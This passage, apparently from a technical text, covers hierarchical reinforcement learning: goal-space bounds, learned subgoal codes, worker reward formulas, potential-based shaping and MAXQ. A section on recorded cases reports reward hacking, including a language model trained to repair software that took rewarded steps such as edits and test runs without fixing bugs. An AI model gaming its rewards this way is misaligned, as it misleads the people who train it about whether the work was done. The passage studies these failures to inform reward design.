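Here $P_\pi(s_{t+k} \mid s)$ is the probability of each state $k$ steps after starting from $s$ and following $\pi$. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The bound needs some $\varphi$ that keeps a weighted average of these mismatches below $\epsilon$ for every state and every behaviour:

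$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{c}\gamma^{k-1} w_k\,\epsilon_k(s,\pi) \le \epsilon$$

The weight $w_k$ is 1 before the last step and $1/(1-\gamma)$ at the last step, because the state in which the worker finishes affects everything afterwards. If the condition holds, then

$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) \le \frac{2\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{c})}\,\epsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute task reward in any state. (Nachum and colleagues write the bound with the sum of the discounted weights, which simplifies to $1/(1-\gamma)$.)

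The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps per subgoal and task rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier of $\epsilon$ is about 2,070, but no policy can have a value above 100. The bound is therefore informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.05. In the parcel example, a careful walk always ends with the parcel in the robot's hands, but the worker drops it 40% of the time whichever position the manager requests, so the mismatch at the end of a leg is at least 0.4.

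A large $\epsilon$ doesn't prove that a goal space is bad, because the mismatch counts every difference between states, including differences that the task reward ignores. A goal space that leaves out the robot's posture may have a large $\epsilon$ without losing any task reward.

The result assumes a Markov decision process with bounded task rewards that depend only on the state, and a manager that chooses at fixed intervals. It compares the best possible managers, so it leaves out how hard they are to train. Using the full state may lose almost nothing by this measure but still leave the manager with an impossible learning problem.

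### Learning codes from the bound

Nachum and colleagues turned the bound into a way of training $f$. The network $f$ computes a code for each state, and a second network, $\varphi$, predicts the code of the state the agent will reach from the current state and the next $c$ actions. Training moves the codes of states the agent reached towards the prediction and pushes the codes of randomly chosen states away from it.

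They proved that the same bound holds if these predictions fit the true outcomes closely enough in every case and the worker maximises a slightly altered pseudo-reward:

$$\log\frac{\rho(s')}{P_\pi(s' \mid s)} - D\big(f(s'),\,g\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the state the worker reaches $k$ steps after $s$, $D$ is a distance between codes, and $\rho$ is a background distribution over states, in practice the agent's stored experience. The logarithm adjusts for how common a state is and how likely the worker's behaviour is to reach it. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover the trained agent, because the practical algorithm averages over stored experience, while the theorem requires the worst case. The algorithm also treats each behaviour as a fixed sequence of actions, which can't adjust when an action has an unexpected result.

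Nachum and colleagues tested two-number codes on mazes and block-pushing tasks with the simulated ant, and on mazes with a simple point mass. In some versions, a small top-down image replaced the agent's coordinates. They compared their codes with the agent's x-y position, the whole observation, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) and codes trained only through the manager's task reward. Outside the point-mass mazes, only their codes performed nearly as well as the x-y position after 10 million steps. In their view, the autoencoder failed because it had to reconstruct everything, including joint velocities that hardly matter for navigation.

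### Codes that are good for values but not for actions

HIQL, the offline two-level method, takes its subgoal codes from its value function. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that such codes can omit information the worker needs. For example, suppose an agent on a number line can move one step left or right. The value of a state depends only on its distance to the goal, $|s-g|$, so a code that stores this distance is enough to compute every value exactly. But goals one step to the left and one step to the right have the same code, so the worker can't tell which way to go.

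Hyeon and colleagues call a code action-sufficient if

$$I(A; G \mid S, Z) = 0$$

where $A$ is the optimal action, $G$ the full goal, $S$ the state and $Z$ the code. The left-hand side, a conditional mutual information, measures how much the full goal would still reveal about the best action once the state and the code are known. If it is above zero, no amount of data or training can make the worker match the optimal policy.

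They tested this on OGBench's cube tasks by giving the worker subgoals from an optimal trajectory, which ruled out mistakes by the manager. Workers with value-trained codes succeeded much less often than workers whose codes were learned together with their policy. This gap may partly explain HIQL's poor results with two cubes. The value function was reliable, as it generally rose along the way to the goal. The choice of codes may matter less in mazes, where *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also let policy training adjust the subgoal codes in a HIQL-style hierarchy and found only a slight improvement.

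### Director

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, an agent that learns its goal space from images while it learns the task. Its world model is a set of networks that compress what the agent has seen into a state of 1,024 numbers and predict how actions change that state and the task reward. The manager and worker both train on sequences that the world model generates.

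Choosing 1,024 numbers would be very hard for a manager, so an autoencoder compresses each state into eight symbols with eight possible values each, which allows about 17 million codes. Every eight steps the manager picks a code, and the decoder expands it into a full 1,024-number goal for the worker. The manager maximises task reward plus a small bonus for reaching states that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, which suggests that they are new. The standard worker receives no task reward, only a measure of similarity to the goal:

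$$r_t = \frac{g \cdot s_{t+1}}{m^{2}}, \qquad m = \max(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert s_{t+1}\rVert)$$

This reward prevents the worker from exploiting ordinary cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two vectors. Near the origin of the state space, a tiny movement can point the state in any direction, so a worker could stay there and still match the direction of every goal. For example, the state (0.03, 0.04) has a cosine similarity of 1 to the goal (3, 4), but Director's reward for it is only 0.01.

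Hafner and colleagues tested Director on four mazes in which a four-legged robot sees through its own camera and receives task reward only while it touches the target. Director solved all four, while DreamerV2, a flat agent with the same kind of world model, solved only the smallest. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with an exploration bonus, solved none reliably, partly because its erratic movements kept flipping the robot over. In another set of tasks, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order. Director succeeded with up to six pads, but Plan2Explore failed completely at six.

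When the manager had to choose all 1,024 numbers directly, Director still did surprisingly well on some tasks but failed on those with rarer rewards. Replacing the worker's reward with the negative straight-line distance to the goal made Director substantially worse. Hafner and colleagues suspect their own reward works better because the manager can set some of the goal's numbers to zero and the worker can then ignore them, whereas with a distance the worker has to match the zeros too. They suggest masks as a more direct way for the manager to mark which parts of the state matter.

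The world model can turn goals back into images, so people can see which goals the manager sets. In Pong, the manager's goal was a higher number on the score display, and the worker achieved it by beating the opponent. The images don't show every part of a goal, such as speed. Hafner and colleagues leave open why Director works so well. The manager's exploration bonus was necessary in the ant maze, which fits Nachum and colleagues' 2019 finding that much of the benefit of two levels comes from exploration.

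Later work has focused on subgoals the worker can't reach. Director's autoencoder can produce any state it has learned, regardless of the agent's current state. In *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) replaced it with decoders that take the current state as input and learn from pairs of states a set number of steps apart, so a code describes a change from the current state. They report better results than agents that use a single fixed distance, and a much smaller gap to flat agents on tasks that need agility. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also works from pixels, but plans with world models at several time scales and needs no trained policy.

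### Subgoals in ordinary language

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) takes its goal space from human instructions. The researchers paired people in a simulated 3D world, where one person typed instructions and the other controlled the avatar. The worker learned to copy the second person's movements given the instructions, and was then frozen. The manager learned partly by copying the first person's instructions and partly from the task reward, and issued an instruction every eight steps.

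In each of the four tasks, the agent had to unlock a gate by placing an object of the right colour on a sensor, and then reach an apple behind the gate. The two hard tasks included distracting objects, so the agent had to look around before choosing. A flat agent with the same data learned only the easy tasks, while the two-level agent learned all four. The manager learned none of the tasks in the time allowed when trained by copying alone or with task reward alone. It did best when the two signals had similar weight.

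Freezing the worker kept the instructions meaningful, because the manager had to use instructions that a worker trained on human language could follow and couldn't develop a private code. The worker still made mistakes at times, and the manager learned to correct them. The manager used "Drop it" more often in the hard tasks, possibly because the worker had picked up the wrong object.

Recent robots use a similar arrangement with larger models. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a vision-language model turns an open-ended request into short commands, and a faster model turns those commands into movements. *Select-to-Act* (2026) restricts the manager to a given set of instructions, and the manager picks the most relevant one every few steps. The manager doesn't have to learn to write sentences, but it can't ask for anything outside the set.

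Checking whether the worker has followed a verbal instruction is harder than checking whether it has reached a position. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that language subgoals let people understand and correct a robot, but need reliable grounding (linking words to the physical scene) and feedback during execution to detect mismatches. If "take the parcel to the desk" counts as done once the robot reaches the desk, the robot can meet the subgoal without bringing the parcel, which is the same flaw as with the x-y position.

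### When different states look alike

A learned goal space can also collapse, meaning the network gives different states the same or nearly the same code. If the network learns codes that make the next code easy to predict, the easiest solution is to give every state the same code. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that a predictor that always outputs this code is then perfectly accurate, although the network has learned nothing useful about the state.

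In a two-level agent, the worker can then succeed without doing anything. If the manager requests the code of a distant room, the robot's current room has the same code, so the worker earns full pseudo-reward while standing still. If the manager requests a different code, the worker can never reach it, and every action brings the same reward.

A collapse can also be partial. In a two-number code, both numbers might depend only on the robot's x coordinate, so that all the codes lie on a line. The worker then earns full pseudo-reward anywhere with the right x, including on the wrong side of a wall. *Dual-Channel Grounded World Modeling (DCGWM)* (2026) calls this dimensional collapse. The standard remedy is a training penalty that applies when either number varies too little or the two duplicate each other.

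Many two-level agents prevent collapse with a contrastive loss, which keeps some codes close together and others apart. A version from *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (2023) is

$$\lVert f(s_t)-f(s_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{\lVert f(s_t)-f(s_{t+c})\rVert^{n}+\epsilon}$$

The first term keeps the codes of consecutive states close, and the second grows when states $c$ steps apart have similar codes. The constants $\beta$ and $n$ set the strength and shape of this penalty, and $\epsilon$ is here a small number that prevents division by zero. With $\beta=1$, $n=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, giving every state the same code produces a loss of 100. Placing consecutive states 0.1 apart and states $c$ steps apart at distance 1 produces a loss of about 1. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*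 (2024) uses a smoother loss with the same aim. Director instead avoids collapse by training its autoencoder to reconstruct the state from the code and encouraging it to use all the available codes.

Sharma and colleagues describe a related failure involving the manager. If their decoders converge early to a few kinds of movement, the manager keeps requesting those, and the agent never collects the varied experience the decoders need to learn others. To keep the subgoals varied early in training, the researchers added a decoder that ignores the current state and can propose any state from past experience. On most tasks, the agent remained competitive without this decoder.

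A code can avoid collapse and still omit what the task needs. Dropping a parcel takes a single step, so a contrastive loss that keeps consecutive states close tends to give "holding the parcel" and "parcel on the floor" similar codes. Designers can test for this by changing one feature of a state and measuring how far the code moves. Nachum and colleagues did this in a block-pushing maze, changing the coordinates of the ant and the block separately. Their code moved much more when they changed the block's coordinates, which mattered more for the task reward. For the delivery robot, designers would change whether it holds the parcel. If the code moves less than the margin allowed for reaching a subgoal, the worker can drop the parcel and still earn full pseudo-reward.

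## Writing the worker's reward

The goal space determines which states count as reaching a subgoal. The designer must also choose the worker's reward along the way, and four formulas cover most of the rewards used in practice. In all of them, $d_t$ is the distance in the goal space between the worker's state after $t$ steps and its subgoal.

### Four common formulas

A sparse reward, like the worker's in the four rooms, is 1 when the worker reaches the subgoal and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor below 1, this favours the quickest route. But it doesn't help the worker find the subgoal, because a near miss and a walk in the wrong direction both receive 0.

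A per-step penalty gives the worker a reward of −1 on every step until the subtask ends. The undiscounted return is then minus the number of steps, so finishing sooner gives a higher return even without discounting. However, failed attempts of the same length still get the same return, no matter how close the worker came to the subgoal.

The negative distance, familiar from the goal spaces above, charges the worker $d_{t+1}$ after each step.

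According to *S3* (2026), a paper on choosing subgoals with predictable effects, most work on shaping rewards in two-level agents concerns the worker and uses this formula. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example. The formula rewards the worker for getting close to the subgoal quickly and staying close, which can be a bad strategy if an obstacle is in the way.

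Suppose the subgoal is two cells away on the other side of a wall, and the distance counts cells as if the wall weren't there. The only way round takes six steps, at distances of 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the penalties add up to 13. Standing still adds a penalty of 2 per step. If the worker has ten steps, it does better to go round, for a total penalty of 13 instead of 20. If it has six, it does better to stay at the wall, for a total of 12, even though it has just enough time to reach the subgoal.

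*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) deals with such cases by measuring distance in a learned space, where a subgoal that is nearby but hard to reach should be far away. (FeUdal Networks instead pays its worker for moving in a requested direction, as Klissarov and colleagues describe.)

The last formula pays for progress, meaning the change in distance:

$$r_{t+1} = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

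The worker receives a reward of 1 for each step toward the subgoal and −1 for each step away from it. Some designers omit the penalty for moving away, which changes what the worker learns.

The table applies these rewards to a worker on a straight line, three steps from its subgoal, with a limit of ten steps. The subtask ends early if the worker reaches the subgoal or falls over, and rewards are not discounted. Pacing means stepping toward the subgoal and then away again, five times.

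| Reward | Walks straight there | Paces for ten steps | Falls on the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of 1 per step | −3 | −10 | −1 |
| Negative distance | −3 | −25 | −3 |
| 1 per step nearer, no charge for steps away | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Signed progress | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Walking scores higher than both alternatives only under the arrival reward and signed progress. A designer can fill in a table like this in a few minutes, before training anything.

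### Stepping back and forth

The one-sided progress reward totals 3 for walking straight to the subgoal and 5 for pacing. Discounting doesn't solve the problem, since with a discount factor of 0.9 the totals are 2.71 for walking and 3.43 for pacing.

The worker can earn more than it does by pacing. Without discounting, it can take six steps nearer and three steps away, arrive on the ninth step and earn 6. The manager then records that the worker reached its subgoal, and the only sign of trouble is that it took nine steps to cover a distance of three. A bonus for arriving wouldn't remove this behaviour, because the worker would collect the bonus as well.

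Signed progress removes the gain. Over any stretch of $T$ steps, each intermediate distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - d_T$$

Without discounting, the worker's rewards and penalties sum to zero if it ends where it began, however long the loop. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for stepping away counts for slightly less than the reward for stepping nearer because it comes one step later, so the pacing worker is left with a total of 0.34. Walking straight to the subgoal still yields far more.

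The cancellation also holds only while the subgoal stays the same. If the manager sends the robot back and forth between two hallways eight steps apart, the worker earns 8 on every trip, or 80 over ten trips. Signed progress prevents loops that the worker makes within a subtask, but pseudo-reward can still accumulate when the manager cycles through the same subgoals.

Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fiatlux*, use signed progress in a simulated task where a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb. They divide progress on each subgoal by the starting distance and keep the result between 0 and 1:

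$$\Phi_g(t) = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{d_0 - d_t}{d_0},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Each step pays the change in $\Phi_g$, multiplied by a weight. Arriving is therefore worth the same from any starting point, and a robot that happens to start far away has no advantage over one that starts close. There are four such terms, for placing the ladder, removing the old bulb, putting it in the disposal crate and fitting the new one. (For removing the old bulb, which starts in its socket, the measure is how far it has moved out.)

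Bushuyeu and colleagues use another rule only for climbing. It rewards the robot for each new maximum height. Climbing the same rung again adds no reward, so this rule also stops the robot from gaining reward by going up and down. But the robot keeps its reward if it climbs back down. They argue that such a rule would be wrong for disposal, because the robot could carry the old bulb almost to the crate, drop it and keep nearly all the reward.

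That example doesn't quite show the difference between the two rules. If the bulb stays where it fell, it is still close to the crate, so signed progress also leaves the robot with nearly full credit. The rules differ when the robot carries the bulb to the crate and then away again, because signed progress then subtracts the credit. The rest of the reward discourages dropping the bulb beside the crate. It includes a penalty for dropping the bulb, a bonus of 5 for disposing of it and a bonus of 10 for completing the whole task.

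The robot receives each bonus only once. An inserted bulb stays in its socket, so a bonus on every step would encourage the robot to stand idle until time ran out. These precautions are sensible, but the reported baselines are a robot that holds still, one that moves at random and a pretrained model used without further training. None of them learned from this reward, so their results can't show whether it works.

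### Ending the episode early

Suppose a worker's reward at each step is minus its distance to the subgoal, and the worker is at distance 2 and can't yet get any closer. Over ten steps its rewards total −20. If it falls over on the first step and the episode ends, its total is only −2. The worker therefore learns to fall over, although the reward was meant to draw it towards its subgoal.

Even a worker that walks perfectly may do better by falling. From distance 2, walking is better, with a total penalty of only 1. But from distance 4, walking incurs a total penalty of 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, while falling at once incurs 4. The gap grows with distance, because the total penalty for walking rises roughly with the square of the distance and the penalty for falling only in proportion to it. A constant penalty per step has the same problem in a simpler form, because ending the episode in any way avoids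 the remaining penalties.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, changed the worker's reward for this reason in their Bipedal Soccer task, where a two-legged agent has to dribble a ball to a target. (The paper's main subject is a way of making the manager take the worker's reward into account.) Their manager asks for a change $g_t$ in the agent's state, covering its position, velocity and feet. In their other tasks the worker receives the negative distance between the state it was asked for and the state it reached:

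$$r_w = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert$$

In Bipedal Soccer, falls often ended the episode early, so they added the largest possible distance between two goals:

$$r_w = \lVert g_{\max} - g_{\min}\rVert - \lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert$$

This offset is meant to make every reward positive, so that a worker that falls loses the rewards it would have earned by staying up. If the largest distance is 10, a worker stuck at distance 2 earns 80 over ten steps, but only 8 if it falls on the first.

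Kreidieh and colleagues report that falls were frequent, but they neither say that the worker had learned to fall on purpose nor compare the task with and without the offset. The paper is therefore better evidence that practitioners guard against the problem than of how often it occurs.

An offset can also create the opposite problem if the subtask ends on arrival. A worker one step from its subgoal then receives 10 for arriving at once but 90 for waiting next to it for ten steps. Kreidieh and colleagues avoid this because their manager sets a new subgoal at fixed intervals, and reaching the current one early doesn't cut off the worker's reward. In general, adding a constant to each step's reward preserves the ranking of behaviours only if the worker can't affect the number of steps.

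### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Signed progress is close to a general method for giving an agent extra rewards without changing what it should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

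They proved that the best policy for the combined reward is also best for the ordinary reward, whatever $\Phi$ is. They also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make the agent learn a worse policy in some environment, unless one assumes more about that environment.

The proof is a discounted version of the cancellation above. Over an episode of $N$ steps, with ordinary return $U$, the return with shaping is

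$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, because it depends only on the starting state. If the other term is zero, shaping adds the same amount to the return of every behaviour and doesn't change how they rank.

Suppose the worker starts three steps from its subgoal, with a reward of 1 on arrival, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\Phi = -d$. If it walks straight there, it receives shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which add up to exactly 3 after discounting. If it paces for ten steps instead, its discounted shaping rewards also add up to 3, provided the potential of the final state is zero. Walking straight there therefore earns 0.81 more, from the discounted arrival reward, which is the same difference as without shaping.

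With shaping, the worker learns sooner whether it is moving toward its subgoal. Its first step earns 1.2 if it moves nearer and −0.6 if it moves away, while the arrival reward alone would be zero in both cases. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) cites Wiewiora's result that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates have $\Phi$ added to them. Shaping therefore amounts to an initial guess at the values, which speeds up learning if the guess is good.

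The time saved by potential-based shaping varies. In 2023, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. The potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their weights, which is useful when a worker's reward has many terms to balance.

### The potential where a subtask ends

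The guarantee can fail if the designer ignores the potential of the final state, as *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows with an example. An agent can end the episode in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and entering the second is worth $100 + 10\gamma$. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as nearly every discount factor in use is.

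Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. A state can keep its normal potential in episodes that continue past it.

The condition matters more for a worker than for most agents because its subtasks are so short. If the manager sets a new subgoal every ten steps and each subtask counts as an episode, the worker reaches a final state every ten steps. Under Grześ's rule, a worker that runs out of time at distance 3 from its subgoal receives that distance as a positive reward on its last step. This reward only cancels earlier penalties, although it looks like a reward for failing. Without it, the worker would also be rewarded for ending near the subgoal.

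A designer may want to reward the worker for ending near its subgoal. A robot that stops one step short of a doorway has often done something useful, and the manager can set the doorway as the subgoal again. Signed progress without the final correction, as in *Fiatlux*, rewards such partial progress. *Tev* (2026), which builds long tasks for AI agents, explicitly makes the same choice. Its reward is a difference in potential, but it gives up Ng and colleagues' guarantee so that a partly finished task scores higher than an untouched one. It keeps the weaker guarantee that any attempt that passes the final check scores higher than any that fails it.

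This weaker property is a reasonable minimum for a worker, but it depends on the final check being correct. The worker that presses against a wall is rewarded for being near the doorway, although that position may be useless to the manager.

### The optimum that shaping preserves

Ng and colleagues' theorem compares a reward with and without shaping. A worker's unshaped reward is already a pseudo-reward, so shaping that preserves the worker's best policy can't make that policy good for the task.

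The robot on the wet floor is an example. Its worker prefers the six-step wet route, worth 0.59, to the dry one, worth 0.39. With $\Phi = -d$, where $d$ is the length of the shortest route, shaping adds 6 to both values, making them 6.59 and 6.39. The worker still prefers the wet route, though shaping may well speed up its learning.

A potential that is low in wet cells doesn't help either, because the worker loses reward on entering the water and regains it, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. To change the worker's choice, the designer has to change the underlying reward, for example by adding a penalty for each wet cell that is never offset later. An extra reward that corrects a bad pseudo-reward must break the theorem's condition, because it has to change which policy is best.

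The theorem is more useful when the underlying reward is the task reward. Okudo and Yamada use subgoals this way in a single-level agent. Their potential is a constant times the number of subgoals the agent has achieved so far, in a fixed order, so it rises at each subgoal and doesn't fall when the agent moves on. They report that giving a high potential only to the subgoal states worked poorly. This makes sense because the agent then loses the added reward as soon as it leaves a subgoal.

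They asked ten people without relevant expertise to choose subgoals for two navigation tasks, one of them on a four-room floor, and also tested a task in which a robot picks up an object. Their agent learned faster than a standard agent and than agents that used subgoals in other ways. A poor subgoal may slow this agent's learning, but the policy that earns it the most reward is still the best policy for the task, provided the potential is reset at the end, as Grześ requires. A feudal worker given the same subgoal has no such guarantee, because it is rewarded only for reaching the subgoal.

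### Recorded cases

Clear published cases of a worker exploiting its pseudo-reward inside a manager-worker agent are hard to find. Papers on these agents mostly report task reward, so a worker that paces back and forth may only show up as a poor result. The best-documented cases come from single-level agents, where a reward for intermediate steps led the agent away from the task.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* describes one of the oldest cases, which is close to the pacing example. An agent had to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. When the designers rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

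*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, many from the researchers involved. In one, agents fighting a set of battles from the game StarCraft II earned reward for reducing enemy units' health or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents stopped finishing these units off and instead let their shields recover before attacking again. The reward had the same flaw as one-sided progress, since agents gained reward when the shields went down but lost none when they came back up.

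In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players also score points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels of the dungeon killing monsters, though the aim of the game is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom and return with it.

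A learned reward can have the same fault. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small grid in which an agent should water tomatoes. The true reward function rewards the agent the first time it visits each tomato. One method in the comparison learned a reward function from preferences between behaviours, and that function rewarded the agent every time it entered a cell with a tomato. The agent therefore stayed at a single tomato and kept collecting reward.

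In most of these cases, the agent could repeat an event that the designer expected to happen once or to lead toward the goal. A worker has less time to do this because the manager soon gives it another subgoal. It can earn 6 instead of 3 in ten steps, whereas the boat could circle until the game ended. The manager may also learn to avoid subgoals that yield little task reward. This limits the damage from any one subtask, but the worker has the same incentive in the next one.

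Exploiting a reward doesn't always require a loop. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model to repair software. At first, the model received a reward only for a working repair, which it almost never produced. Training compared several attempts at the same problem, so when all of them scored zero, the model had nothing to learn from. The trainers then added partial credit for steps such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. Scores now differed between attempts and training could continue, but the model made more edits and ran more tests without fixing the bugs.

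The partial credit gave the model something to learn from, as shaping is supposed to. It failed because the model could easily take the rewarded steps without getting any closer to a repair. A worker whose manager keeps setting an unreachable subgoal is in a similar position, and it will learn whatever earns the most reward on the way.

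## Valuing the state in which a subtask ends

A worker told to leave a room may have two doors available. Going through either one completes the subtask, but one door may open beside the goal and the other at the far end of a corridor. To choose well, the worker needs a reward that reflects the reward the agent can collect after the subtask ends.

Dietterich (1999) analysed this problem in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2000. In MAXQ, a programmer divides the task into subtasks, and the agent learns a policy for each one. The programmer gives each subtask a termination condition, a list of the actions and other subtasks it can use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end.

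The pseudo-reward applies only when a MAXQ subtask ends. Until then, the subtask learns from the task reward, unlike a feudal worker under reward hiding. On the wet floor, a MAXQ worker would lose a point for each wet cell. This loss outweighs the 0.2 it gains by arriving sooner, so it would take the dry route.

### Splitting a value between parent and child

In Dietterich's main example, a taxi drives around a grid of 25 squares, four of which are marked. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to another, or sometimes to the same one. Every action has a reward of −1, delivering the passenger adds 20, and trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place subtracts 10.

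The whole task, called Root, has two subtasks, Get and Put. Get calls Navigate to drive to the passenger and then takes the action Pickup. Put calls Navigate to drive to the destination and then takes the action Putdown. A task that calls another is its parent and manager, so Get is a worker to Root and a manager to Navigate.

Let $Q(i,s,a)$ be the reward the agent expects within subtask $i$ if it runs child $a$ from state $s$ and then follows its policy until $i$ ends. MAXQ splits this value in two:

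$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

The first term is the task reward the agent expects while the child runs. The second, the completion function, is the reward it expects for finishing the parent afterwards:

$$C(i,s,a) = \sum_{s',N} P(s',N \mid s,a)\,\gamma^{N}\, Q(i,s',\pi_i(s'))$$

Here $s'$ is the state in which the child ends, $N$ is the number of steps it takes and $\pi_i$ is the parent's policy. The two terms correspond to the two parts of the target in the manager's Q-learning update, the reward collected while the child runs and the discounted value of what follows. If the child is a subtask, its value splits in the same way, and so on down to single actions.

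Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, and the passenger's destination is seven moves from the pickup point. The value of this state, without discounting, is the sum of four terms:

- −1 for the move north.
- 0 for finishing Navigate, because the taxi has now arrived.
- −1 for finishing Get, which only needs the Pickup action.
- 12 for finishing Root, since seven moves and a Putdown cost 8 and the delivery earns 20.

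The sum is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10. Counting directly gives the same answer, because the taxi takes ten actions and receives 20 for the delivery.

The split lets each subtask ignore irrelevant parts of the state. Navigate needs the taxi's position and its target, but not the passenger's location. A full table for Navigate has 500 states × 4 targets × 4 moves = 8,000 entries, while a table based only on the taxi's square has 25 × 4 × 4 = 400. Dietterich counted 14,000 values for the whole hierarchy without such savings, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning. In his experiments, MAXQ with these savings learned much faster than flat Q-learning. Without them, it did no better than HAMQ, an earlier hierarchical algorithm by Parr and Russell, and sometimes worse.

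### The two-door maze

Dietterich distinguishes two standards for a hierarchy's policy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most task reward of all the policies the hierarchy can express. It may still fall short of the best possible policy, as with the four-room robot that could only travel between hallways. A recursively optimal policy meets a weaker standard, in which each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

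His example is a robot in a room with two doors, both leading to a second room that contains the goal. Each move costs 1. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the first room, and GotoGoal ends when it reaches the goal. The robot needs two more moves to reach the goal after leaving by the upper door and six after leaving by the lower one, so these end states of Exit are worth −2 and −6.

Suppose the robot is two moves from leaving by the lower door and four from leaving by the upper one.

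| | Upper door | Lower door |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to leave the room | 4 | 2 |
| Moves from there to the goal | 2 | 6 |
| Total cost to the task | 6 | 8 |
| Exit's return if both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Exit's return with pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 | −6 | −8 |

With both pseudo-rewards at 0, Exit learns to use the nearer door, and the trip costs 8 instead of 6. This policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Root can't correct the mistake, even if it chooses again at every step, because Exit is the only subtask it can run in the first room.

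Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 repairs the policy. Only the difference between them matters here, since the maze has no discounting. Values of 0 and −4 would also make the robot take the upper door whenever it is less than four moves farther away than the lower one. (Potential-based shaping can't make this repair, as it preserves the subtask's best policy.)

Dietterich settled for a recursively optimal policy because it lets the agent solve each subtask without considering where it fits in the larger task, so Get and Put can share one Navigate subtask. But the right values for a subtask's end states depend on what comes next. If the goal moved next to the lower door, the robot would need new pseudo-rewards for Exit and would have to relearn that subtask's policy.

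### When leaving the room counts as success

For his own experiments, Dietterich divided end states into successes, with a pseudo-reward of 0, and failures, with a fixed penalty such as −100. The penalty was large enough that succeeding was always better than failing. This worked very well on his problems, but he found it easy to make mistakes in deciding which end states counted as successes.

A badly defined subtask can send the robot back and forth between the rooms forever. Suppose the robot can now also move west, and the programmer defines the second room's subtask like the first's, so that it succeeds if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Just inside the upper door, the robot can reach the goal in two moves or leave in one. It takes the shorter option and returns to the first room, where Exit sends it through a door again. The robot reaches the goal only if it starts in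 one of a few cells nearby.

Both subtasks succeed every time, even though the task reward keeps falling. The robot ends the subtask early to avoid the remaining moves to the goal, much as a worker penalized for each step can gain by falling over. It collects no positive pseudo-reward, unlike a worker that paces to collect progress rewards. Dietterich fixes this by counting the second room's subtask as a success only if the robot reaches the goal. Leaving the room still ends the subtask, but as a failure.

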